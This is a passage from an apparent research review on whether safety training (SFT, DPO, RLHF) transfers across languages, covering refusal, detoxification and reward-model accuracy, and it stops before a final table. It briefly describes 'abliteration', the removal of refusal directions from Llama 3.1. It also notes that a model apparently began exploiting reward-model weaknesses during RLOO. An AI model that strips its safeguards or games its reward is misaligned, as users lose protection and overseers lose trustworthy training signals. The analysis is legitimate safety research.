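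Of the reward models in *MM-Eval*, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model did best on safety, averaging 82% over ten languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested it on safety pairs in four Indian languages that have much less text, and it scored 54% in Bodo, 44% in Santali, 48% in Manipuri and 63% in Odia. Given two answers to a question about hotwiring cars, it scored the safe one higher in English and Hindi but the unsafe one higher in Bodo. Results were similar on translations of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Shen and colleagues used, ranging from 50% in Odia to 61% in Santali. The near-chance accuracy in *The Language Barrier* was therefore not just due to a weak reward model, since a much stronger one also fails when a language has little enough text, as the pretraining view predicts.

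But Ghosal and colleagues also raised the accuracy without further pretraining. They put labelled examples from related languages that have more text, such as Hindi and Bengali, before each pair the reward model had to judge. Accuracy rose to 64% in Bodo, 68% in Santali, 63% in Manipuri and 78% in Odia. Choosing the examples well took some labelled data in the target language, and examples picked at random did not help reliably. Still, the gain of 24 points in Santali means the model had some knowledge of the language that its ordinary scores did not reflect. This would matter for RLHF only if the better scores also produced a safer model, and they measured only the accuracy of the scores.

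### From the results to pretraining

By elimination, Shen and colleagues attribute the gap in harmful answers between the two groups of languages to a lack of low-resource text in pretraining. Untuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers at about the same rate in both groups (77.4% and 80.4%), so the gap must open up during safety training. The safety data contained the same examples in every language, so an imbalance in that data can't be the cause.

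The second step worries me. The data were balanced in number but hardly in quality. NLLB-1.3B translated the training examples, the test prompts, and the replies, so its errors in a language like Kamba enter three times. A model trained on garbled refusals and tested on garbled requests would look much like a model that cannot learn to refuse. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise to their evaluation and that they could not afford a high-quality human check. Training data written by native speakers in even one of the five languages would have helped separate the two explanations.

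Llama-2-chat is a bigger problem for their conclusion. It has the same pretraining as the base model, so any ceiling set by pretraining should apply to it too. Yet its harmful rate was 49% in Hausa, down from 89%, and 44% in Kamba, down from 74%. The Kamba rate is close to its 43% in Chinese. Meta's undisclosed safety data may have covered these languages, so these results don't prove that refusals spread from English. But they do show that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could become considerably safer in Kamba than it did in any of the runs by Shen and colleagues, so those runs did not reach the limit of what safety training can do with this model.

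The other half of the problem, irrelevant replies, fits the pretraining view better, because a model that can't understand a prompt in Mongolian won't give a relevant answer, however good its safety training is. Llama-2-chat had a following rate of 91% in high-resource languages and 37% in low-resource ones. The base model's rates were 33% and 25%, so Meta's training widened the gap from 8 percentage points to 54.

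Shen and colleagues tested their explanation with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual data that they say included low-resource languages. After the same multilingual SFT, the harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2% for ALMA and 70.6% for Llama 2. In high-resource languages, the rates were 55.0% and 57.4%. ALMA's harmful rate was therefore 2.4 points lower in both groups, and its following rate was about 2 points higher in each. If a lack of low-resource text were the bottleneck, the extra pretraining should have helped low-resource languages more. At most, these results suggest that more multilingual pretraining helps a little across all languages.

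They ruled out one alternative explanation, that LoRA adjusts too few parameters for the models to learn refusals in ten languages. When they fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the harmful rate in low-resource languages after SFT was 70.0%, almost the same as with LoRA.

Newer experiments also give the pretraining view some support. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports that, on Qwen-3-8B, the attack success rate for one low-resource language stayed at 96% after SFT and 95% after DPO, while most of the other languages were below 20%. On a second model, the rates for the same language were about 51% and 53%, so the rate varied widely between models but barely between methods. On a second set of prompts, however, the second model's attack success rate was 34% with SFT and 68% with DPO, so the method sometimes matters even in this language.

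### English-only refusal training on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of English-only SFT with English-only preference training on refusal. The closest is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, which used only DPO. It started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed by "abliteration". This technique finds the direction in which a model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then removes it. The study then retrained these models to refuse and tested them in 12 European languages.

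The table gives attack success rates, defined here as the percentage of prompts that got a harmful reply. The high-resource group includes English. The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
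| Refusals removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO in English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| DPO in all 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The study concludes that English-only training is not enough. That is fair for the larger model, which still gave harmful replies to 20% of Slovenian prompts and 14% of Slovak ones, against about 1% with training in all 12 languages. But on the smaller model, English-only DPO used a twelfth of the data and did better in the low-resource languages than training on all 12. Compared with Llama 2, where English training changed the low-resource average by about a point, refusal carried over almost completely to other languages on both models.

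Several things could explain the contrast. Polish and Latvian have much more text than Kamba or Igbo, and Llama 3.1 is more multilingual than Llama 2. Both explanations are consistent with the pretraining view. The models had also already learned to refuse once, and abliteration may leave much of that learning in place, so that a little English DPO is enough to restore refusal in every language. But this can't fully explain the 8B model's results, because in Slovenian it ended up refusing far more reliably than it had before abliteration. The original model gave harmful replies to 34% of the Slovenian prompts, compared with 2% after abliteration and English-only DPO.

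The decision to refuse may have transferred better than the ability to refuse in the language of the prompt. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's replies in the language of the prompt fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so many of the refusals were presumably in English. Refusing in English is safe, but it is of little use to someone who reads only Slovak.

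Further runs on the 8B model each used a single training language. Training on English gave the lowest attack success rates overall. Training on Latvian cut the rate in Latvian from 54% to 8%, but left it at 35% in English and 33% in Polish. Refusals therefore transferred much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. This again suggests that pretraining matters, since the model knows English best. But it also makes the language of safety training at least as important as the test language, and *The Language Barrier* focuses almost entirely on the test language.

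None of this can settle whether DPO caused the wide spread. English-only DPO also lowers toxicity in other languages, but producing less toxic text is not the same as refusing. The missing experiment is SFT on the same English refusals, starting from the same two models.

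## Second view: English preference training transfers better

Researchers have compared SFT and preference training on the same English data for detoxification, a task close to refusal that involves training a model to produce fewer insults, slurs, threats and sexually explicit passages. Preference training on English pairs alone made models much less toxic in languages from Spanish to Korean, while SFT on the better answers from those pairs made them more toxic.

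People who favour preference training explain this by what each method changes inside the model. On their account, a multilingual model represents toxic content in much the same way in all its languages. Preference pairs include toxic text, so training on English pairs can steer the model away from toxic content in its other languages too, without any translated data. SFT data contain only good text, so SFT has no toxic examples to steer the model away from.

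### Detoxification with English pairs alone

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six open models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs. Each pair consists of a clean and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia passage. They tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Professionals translated the openings or wrote them for a specific language. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every opening in 17 languages. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

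The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25, and the perplexity of the text, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it. Lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Model | Toxic before (%) | Toxic after (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
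| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 18.3 |

The best-known result is for mGPT. After English preference training, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged across 17 languages. The chance that a single continuation is toxic can be much lower than these figures. If all prompts were equally risky, a 2.5% chance per continuation would be enough to produce the 46.8%. The drop is still impressive, since even 25 tries rarely produced anything toxic after training. The 17 languages appear to include English, but this has little effect on the average. If mGPT had reached zero in English, the other 16 languages would still average only 4.1%.

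The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained them differently. They updated all the parameters of the two smallest models but less than 2% of the parameters of the other four, which they trained with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. When they trained the small BLOOM model both ways, the QLoRA version stayed more toxic.

Perplexity rose for every model. Part of the rise is due to the task itself, because the most natural continuation of an abusive sentence is often more abuse. The continuations also became less varied in four of the six models, most of all in Aya 23. On tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, the larger BLOOM model scored about the same as before.

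### How a change in English could reach other languages

Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside mGPT. A model of this kind keeps a vector x for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and what the MLP adds is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. The neuron's activation aⱼ is large if x points in a similar direction to its key vector kⱼ. The function f is fixed and nonlinear. The neuron then adds its value vector vⱼ to x, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. mGPT has 24 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 196,608 in total.

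To find the neurons that contribute to toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier on mGPT's internal vectors to tell toxic English comments from harmless ones. The classifier's weights give a direction that represents toxicity. Of the 100 value vectors closest to this direction, they kept the 36 whose neurons were active, on average, while mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

Many of the 36 value vectors promote words from several languages. One raises the probability of words for sex in English, Spanish, Italian and Russian. Another promotes "propaganda", its Russian counterpart and the German word for "politician". The key vectors are also multilingual. Although the neurons were selected using only English prompts, they were active on toxic prompts in many other languages, and their activation fell in every language after English DPO.

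Li and colleagues then changed the activations directly, without any training. Lowering all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising four of them made mGPT complete "I want to" with sexual content in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

Together these findings explain the transfer. A toxic Spanish prompt produces an internal vector close to that of its English equivalent, so it activates the same keys, and the matching values make toxic words more likely, including Spanish ones. DPO on English pairs slightly adjusts the model's weights so that toxic English prompts no longer activate those keys. Toxic Spanish prompts pass through the same weights, so they stop activating the keys too.

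The explanation has gaps. Li and colleagues couldn't name a toxic theme for at least 12 of the 36 value vectors, and some of the themes they did name are harmless, such as exclamations and terms from legislation. More seriously, the experiment with lowered activations shows that suppressing these neurons is enough to make mGPT less toxic, but not that DPO works mainly by suppressing them.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on four other models. They trained each model with DPO, then set only the most toxic neurons in the original model to their activations after DPO. If DPO worked through these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

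The rest of the effect comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, which reduced toxicity overall. Yang and colleagues used only English prompts, so they did not test whether these shifts also occur in other languages. Li and colleagues measured the drop in toxicity directly, so their main result holds regardless of which neurons caused it. But the 36 neurons probably account for only a small part of the drop, at least in larger models.

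### Why sentence retrieval predicts transfer

If shared representations explain this transfer, English DPO should work best in the languages whose internal vectors lie closest to those of English. Li and colleagues measured this closeness with bilingual sentence retrieval, using 200 toxic prompts available in every language. They used the model's vector for a prompt in Italian, for example, to look for its English version among the English prompts. Retrieval accuracy is the share of correct matches, averaged over the model's layers.

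Detoxification can transfer from English to other languages because each neuron's activation depends on the product kⱼ · x. When an Italian prompt and its English version have nearly the same x, they activate nearly the same neurons, so any change DPO makes to the English response carries over almost fully to the Italian one. When the two vectors are far apart, DPO may leave the response in the other language largely as it was.

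The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage drop in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. Based on the squares of these correlations, retrieval accuracy accounts for roughly a third to three fifths of the variation in that drop between languages.

Romance and Germanic languages had both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest drops in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining, had the smallest drops. Li and colleagues attribute these languages' poor alignment with English partly to this lack of text, and they see their results as support for earlier findings that safety training carries over poorly to low-resource languages. Their account is largely compatible with the view that pretraining sets the limit, because preference training works through shared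 representations, and pretraining determines how much a language shares with English.

Languages such as Igbo and Zulu could not be tested because Perspective API doesn't cover them. If the correlation holds beyond the 17 languages tested, detoxification should work considerably less well in languages like Igbo and Zulu.

### The same preferred answers under SFT and DPO

Li and colleagues trained only with DPO. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) also used SFT, and tested for social bias as well as toxicity in up to 20 languages. They began with seven instruction-tuned models (models already trained to follow requests) but dropped three that often failed to reply in the language of the prompt.

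All the training data were in English. The SFT data were about 95,000 harmless comments from news sites, to reduce toxicity, and about 95,000 sentences with the gender, ethnicity or age changed, to reduce bias (for example, "women like shopping" becomes "men like shopping"). The DPO data were the same toxicity pairs that Li and colleagues used, and 1,100 pairs on bias.

As a control, they also trained with SFT on the prompts and clean continuations from the toxicity pairs, without the toxic continuations. If DPO succeeded only because its clean continuations were better examples than the news comments, this SFT should have succeeded too.

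The table gives toxicity in the languages other than English. Each figure is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts and languages.

| Model | Before | SFT on news comments | SFT on the pairs' clean answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
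| Gemma 2 9B IT | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |

DPO cut toxicity by 37% to 41% in three models and by 11% in Gemma. Elsewhere the paper gives Gemma's starting score as 0.481, which would make its cut smaller. SFT raised toxicity in all four models, whichever data it used, so the choice of good answers can't explain why DPO did better.

The prompts in the preference pairs are ordinary Wikipedia passages, so SFT on the clean answers teaches a model to continue an encyclopedia article. The test requires a clean continuation of an abusive sentence, and none of the examples shows one. DPO uses the same neutral prompts, but it also trains on the toxic continuations, making them less likely. So here too, DPO had extra information as well as a different loss.

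SFT also used a different optimizer and a learning rate 30 times as high as preference training did, and it has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. All four models had already been through instruction tuning, and some through safety training, so heavy SFT on unrelated text may have undone part of that training. This could explain why toxicity rose, but it explains less well why SFT failed to lower toxicity, because SFT on the clean answers did not help the original base models either, and they had no such training to lose.

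More fundamentally, the control can't show that a gain from SFT would have spread less well to other languages than an equal gain from DPO, because SFT produced no gain that could spread. SFT did not lower toxicity in English either, where Neplenbroek and colleagues describe the results as similar to those in other languages. The experiment does show that DPO detoxifies models and that its effect reaches other languages.

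The results on bias suggest that gains from SFT can carry over to other languages. SFT on the altered sentences reduced bias in nearly all cases on the study's three tests, and on one of them it helped more in other languages, particularly Dutch and Turkish, than in English. DPO on bias pairs reduced bias on all three tests only for the two Aya models. The DPO dataset was about 85 times smaller than the SFT dataset, and Neplenbroek and colleagues think DPO might have done as well with more pairs.

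The effect of supervised detoxification also depends on the language of the training data. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, found that SFT on neutral English text slightly raised the average toxicity of Aya Expanse, while SFT on neutral Spanish or German text lowered it.

### What English detoxification costs other languages

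After DPO to reduce toxicity, Llama 3.1 Instruct replied in the language of the prompt less often. In one example, it answered a German prompt with toxic German text before training and with harmless text in another language afterwards. English-only DPO on refusals had a similar side effect on Llama 3.1.

The toxicity scores in the table cover only continuations in the language of the prompt, so switching languages does not explain the drop. The two Aya models also became much less toxic without switching languages more often, but they became less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured fluency on harmless everyday sentences, so the loss is not just the awkwardness of continuing an insult politely. SFT on toxicity data weakened the models' ability to answer questions, made their text less varied, and led them to reply in the wrong language more often.

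Toxicity fell more in some languages than in others. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the drop with each language's share of Common Crawl using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative value here means that toxicity fell further in languages with more text on the web. They report correlations between −0.4 and −0.6 for all but the Aya models, although their table lists −0.30 for Gemma 2 9B IT. The correlation was close to zero for the Aya models, which Cohere deliberately trained on 23 languages. Each language's share of Aya's training collection did not predict the drop either.

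They also tried to reproduce the sentence-retrieval finding with a related measure, how similar a model's vectors are for the same sentence in English and another language. This similarity predicted the drop in toxicity for the two Gemma models but not for Llama 3.1 or Aya 23, and for Aya Expanse the correlation was in the opposite direction. Retrieval accuracy therefore does not reliably predict transfer in a new model.

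Despite DPO's success, Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend detoxifying a model in the language people will use it in, especially for low-resource languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) takes a similar position, calling the transfer of safety between languages unreliable and warning that what a model learns from English preferences can work poorly in other cultures.

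### Continuing a toxic sentence is not refusing a request

The main objection to using these results as evidence about refusal is that toxicity tests give the model a different task. The model receives the beginning of a text and passes if its continuation contains nothing abusive. In a refusal test, it receives a request and has to recognise that answering would cause harm. A calmly written recipe for a poison would probably pass a toxicity test, because it contains no insults, but would fail a refusal test.

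The detoxified models continue abusive prompts instead of refusing them. Neplenbroek and colleagues read some of the continuations and found that models trained with DPO often continue the abusive opening as if it were a quotation in a news report. Given a violent homophobic threat in Chinese, mGPT generated a threat to kill a family before detoxification and a milder promise to judge the people addressed afterwards.

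Detoxification also requires the same change whatever the prompt, fewer toxic words, so a general shift in the model's output can achieve much of it. Refusal depends on the request, since a model should decline to explain how to poison someone but still explain how to store bleach safely. It has to detect harmful intent in each language, often in a politely worded request with no toxic words for the 36 neurons to respond to. This would make refusal harder to carry over to other languages, whichever training method is used.

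Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They contrast their result with earlier findings of limited transfer for refusing malicious instructions, and suggest that how well preference training carries over depends on the task. They do not claim to show that refusals carry over.

Still, their results count against one version of the pretraining view. In Shen and colleagues' runs, English-only PPO barely made Llama 2 safer in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Li and colleagues trained the same base model with English DPO, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by 34 points across a group of languages that included those four. Llama 2 evidently knew the four languages well enough for English preference training to change what it wrote in them, so the weak transfer of refusal must have had some other cause, such as the harder task or the poor PPO run. This comparison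 can't be extended to Hausa or Kamba, because nobody measured toxicity in those languages.

SFT is also better suited to refusal than to detoxification, because the model trains on the kind of harmful request it will be tested on, paired with a refusal. In the English-only runs on Llama 2, SFT produced a gain in English, but that gain carried over to other languages as little as PPO's did. DPO's clear advantage in detoxification may therefore shrink or vanish for refusal.

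### Preference training for helpfulness

Helpfulness is another test of whether English preferences carry over, because a model can't become more helpful just by avoiding certain words. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23, which had received SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They compared DPO with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. In their RLOO runs, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, a reward model scored both, and training made the higher-scoring one more likely.

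Each training run used 50,000 prompts, either all in English or spread across English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya 23. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Training | English | Languages absent from the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 18.5 | 2.0 |
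| RLOO, English only | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| DPO, five languages | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| RLOO, five languages | 25.0 | 19.4 |

With English training data only, DPO gained 18.5 points in English and 2 points in the other languages, about a ninth as much. RLOO gained 9 points in English and about four fifths as much in the other languages. These fractions are rough because the English figures come from only 200 prompts and have a standard error of more than 6 points. DPO's gain in the other languages is barely distinguishable from zero.

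DPO's weak result here fits badly with its success in detoxification. Dang and colleagues think that RLOO carries over better because the model trains on its own fresh answers, which lets it learn beyond the fixed set of pairs. If so, "preference training" is too broad a category for a claim about transfer, because the result depends on which kind one uses. (PPO also uses fresh answers and transferred poorly on Llama 2, but with a much weaker reward model.)

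Adding four languages to the data helped RLOO far more than it helped DPO. The models may have learned partly to avoid text that sounds translated, because in the languages other than English, one answer in each pair was a machine translation from English, and the reward model usually ranked it lower. With a larger dataset of 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages, RLOO's results worsened after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit weaknesses of the reward model in some languages.

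When Wu and colleagues reused reward models across languages, human judges preferred the result to the unaligned model in up to 70% of cases or slightly more. But neither study gave a second copy of the model further SFT on the preferred answers for comparison, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did for toxicity. The two studies therefore show that preference training for helpfulness can carry over to other languages, but not that it does so better than SFT.

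## Third view: well-chosen supervised data does as well

SFT failed at detoxification, but the training examples used for that task contained no requests to refuse. Other researchers have applied SFT to harmful requests in several languages, each paired with a safe answer chosen for its quality. SFT alone then made a model about as safe as SFT followed by DPO.

### The Aya experiment

The main evidence comes from Aakanksha and colleagues, who paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers marked each prompt as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local harm, which only people who know the culture would understand. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is a global harm, while a Hindi request for ways to threaten Dalits (a group at the bottom of India's caste system) into leaving school is a local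 one.

For training data, they took 100 of these prompts per language and had Cohere's Command R+ model write variants. They collected two answers to each variant, one from Command R+ and one from the 35-billion-parameter Aya 23, and had GPT-4 pick the better one. This produced 5,457 safety examples. They added about 30,000 examples of ordinary tasks, so that safety made up 15% of the mix. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 on this mix in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

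The table shows the share of harmful replies to the same prompts in all six languages, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's on ordinary requests.

| Training | Harmful replies (%) | Wins (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Aya 23) | 31.3 | – | – |
| SFT on randomly chosen answers | 21.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 13.6 | 67.4 | 27.0 |
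| DPO alone | 22.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| SFT on preferred answers, then DPO | 14.2 | 71.0 | 26.1 |

SFT on the preferred answers cut harmful replies by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. Most of this gap comes from French, where the harmful reply rates were 15.5% and 18.4% respectively. Across the other five languages, the two models' average rates were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

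Choosing better answers mattered far more than adding DPO. SFT on randomly chosen answers lowered the harmful rate by 10.3 points, and choosing the better answer of each pair lowered it by another 7.4. When the training data contained only safety examples, choosing the better answer instead of a random one lowered the rate by 12.2 points.

On ordinary requests, adding DPO raised the win rate from 67.4% to 71%, a gain of about 43 answers out of 1,200. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by DPO gives the best balance between safety and general ability. However, the model trained with both stages lost more of its ability to translate than the model trained with SFT alone. On a standard measure of translation out of English, the original model scored 32.3, the SFT model 29.5 and the model with both stages 25.7.

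One result does favour DPO. When the safety data contained only local harms, the model trained with both SFT and DPO gave harmful replies to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones, compared with 10.9% and 11.0% for SFT alone. With both kinds of harm in the data, the two methods were again almost level. Oddly, adding global examples made the DPO model worse even on global prompts, and Aakanksha and colleagues call for further research into the difference.

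### What native speakers found

GPT-4 chose the training answers and also graded the results, so a model could have scored well just by matching GPT-4's preferences. To check this, Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers rate replies to a sample of 100 prompts across the six languages.

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 (%) | Harmful according to native speakers (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
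| Original Aya 23 | 30.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 11.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 |
| DPO alone | 22.3 | 38.3 | 75.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 79.7 |

The native speakers found roughly twice as much harm as GPT-4. GPT-4 was most lenient towards the SFT model, counting fewer than half as many harmful replies as the native speakers, so imitating GPT-4's preferences may have slightly inflated that model's score. But the native speakers ranked the four models in the same order as GPT-4 did. By their count, SFT cut harmful replies by 55%, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 46%. Even if they rated 100 prompts in every language, chance could still explain the 5-point gap between the two trained models. These ratings give no evidence that DPO made the SFT model safer.

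Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and the native speakers as high, but two raters who both call most replies harmless will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is roughly 0.4 for each model, far below the 0.86 that Deng and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's labels seem good enough to rank these four models, but they greatly understate how much harm remains. Native speakers judged a quarter of the replies harmful even for the safest model.

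### Why DPO did poorly without SFT

DPO alone left the model slightly more harmful than SFT on randomly chosen answers, even though only DPO used GPT-4's preferences. DPO alone also had a rate of harmful answers 8 to 10 points higher than SFT followed by DPO in each of the three data mixes that Aakanksha and colleagues tried.

Nearly all of the added safety in the two-stage model therefore came from SFT. When other finished models refuse in Hindi, much of that behavior may also come from the SFT stage.

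DPO may have been weak here partly because it trains on the relative probability of two answers. In this experiment both answers came from other, larger models, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 might rarely have written anything like either of them. Changing which of two unlikely answers is more likely may have little effect on what the model writes. SFT first makes such answers likely, and DPO can then refine them. English-only DPO did restore refusals in the abliterated Llama 3.1, but that model had learned to refuse before it was abliterated.

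The learning rate may also have weakened the DPO results. Aakanksha and colleagues tried two rates for DPO and chose the lower one, which was 600 times lower than their rate for SFT. DPO usually needs a lower rate than SFT, but in Neplenbroek and colleagues' detoxification experiments it was only 30 times lower. If the rate was too low to change the model much, DPO would look weak even if the method works well.

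Safety gains from SFT may be less robust than those from DPO to later changes in the model. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) used the same 15% safety mix and tested merging, which combines the parameters of several separately trained models into one. Merging SFT models raised harmful output by 4.6% on average compared with a single model trained on the mix, whereas merging DPO models improved safety by 2.2%. The effect varied by language, and one way of merging SFT models cut harmful output in Hindi by 12%.

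### Six well-resourced languages

The Aya experiment supports a narrower claim than the third view makes. Aakanksha and colleagues trained Aya 23 on safe answers in all six languages they tested, so the results don't show how far refusal learned in English would spread. They also had about 1,000 harmful prompts in each of Serbian and Filipino, which they could have used to test transfer, but they tested only languages that Aya 23 was built to handle.

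None of the six languages is nearly as low-resource as Igbo or Kamba. Hindi probably comes closest, and both trained models gave harmful replies somewhat more often in Hindi than in English (14.2% against 11.5% with SFT alone, and 15.5% against 11.6% with DPO added). The experiment doesn't show whether SFT alone would work as well as SFT with DPO in a language that barely appears in the model's training data.

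This kind of SFT also depends on preference labels, because the better answer in each pair has to be identified. GPT-4 can do that in French, but in a language such as Bodo or Santali, where a strong reward model did no better than guessing, the selection could be close to random. In the Aya experiment, random selection reduced the improvement by 7.4 points. A shortage of reliable judges would therefore hurt both methods.

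### Refusals without preference pairs

There is a way to obtain good refusals without comparing answers. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, used it on an earlier Aya model with 13 billion parameters, which covers 101 languages. They call it safety context distillation, and it works in three steps:

1. Put a preamble before each harmful prompt, in the language of the prompt. It asks the model to check whether the request is harmful and, if so, to explain that it does not engage in such requests.
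2. Record the model's answers, most of which are now refusals.
3. Remove the preamble and train the model with SFT to give the same answers to the bare prompts.

The preamble alone made Aya reject 88% of the harmful prompts in multilingual AdvBench, with the lowest rates in Scottish Gaelic (72%) and Hindi (77%). Such preambles also make models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Üstün and colleagues therefore did not want to keep it permanently, and the third step trains the model to refuse without it. They used an early version of Aya as the teacher, with 1,360 training prompts per language, and gave the resulting refusals a weight of 3% in the full fine-tuning mix.

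Native speakers rated the results in English, Arabic and Hindi. The model gave harmful replies to 89–90% of the test prompts without safety training and to 4–11% after distillation. GPT-4 rated more languages. By its ratings, the harmful rate was 65% in Zulu and 71% in Scottish Gaelic before distillation, and no higher than 13% in any language afterwards. The student gave harmful replies to 5% of the prompts without the preamble, fewer than its teacher, which gave them to 12% with it.

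The Zulu and Gaelic results are the best evidence that SFT can teach refusal in low-resource languages. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on translated refusals, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa and hardly at all in Kamba. Aya's harmful rate fell by more than 50 points in Zulu. Aya's base model, mT5, was pretrained on all 101 languages, so this contrast fits the view that pretraining sets the limit. Machine-translated training data need not prevent success either, since Üstün and colleagues machine-translated both the preambles and the prompts.

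Many of the training prompts and all the test prompts came from AdvBench, so the model may do worse on other kinds of requests. Only GPT-4 rated the Zulu and Gaelic replies. It agreed with native speakers 93% of the time in the three languages where both gave ratings, but far more text exists in those languages than in Zulu or Gaelic. And since every test language was in the safety data, this experiment, too, provides little evidence about how refusal spreads from English.

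The distilled model lost 0.2 to 3.2 points on general benchmarks. On ordinary requests, raters preferred the original model's answers 36% of the time and the distilled model's 28%, with the rest tied. Raters also found the distilled model's refusals apologetic and repetitive, which Üstün and colleagues suggest preference training might fix. The distilled model continued harmless text with something toxic about as often as the original did.

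### The language of the supervised data

SFT can also reduce toxicity if the examples suit the task. Beniwal and colleagues trained Aya Expanse on 300 pairs in a single language, each containing a toxic sentence and a neutral rewrite of it, then asked it to complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Before training, the average toxicity score was 23.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in that average for each training language.

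| Training language | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

Training on Spanish cut toxicity by 45%, and training on Hindi raised it by 42%. In one place, the paper's text attributes to English the improvement that its table lists for Arabic. English data failed here, as they did for Neplenbroek and colleagues.

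Beniwal and colleagues think that detoxification spreads best between languages that share a script and make up a large share of the pretraining text. If so, English should have done at least as well as Spanish and German, since it has the same script and usually the largest share. The seven sets of sentences may also differ in quality or subject, and 300 sentences is a small number. Whatever the reason, an English-only experiment can make SFT look worse than it is. Beniwal and colleagues did not train with DPO, so their results do not show whether DPO would depend as strongly on the training language.

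### When copied refusals make a model less safe

The clearest evidence against the third view is an experiment in which training on a safer model's answers made other models less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, used SFT to train three smaller models to reproduce its answers, and tested them on MultiJail. They then repeated the training using only o1-mini's simple refusals. The table gives the percentage of prompts that got an unsafe reply.

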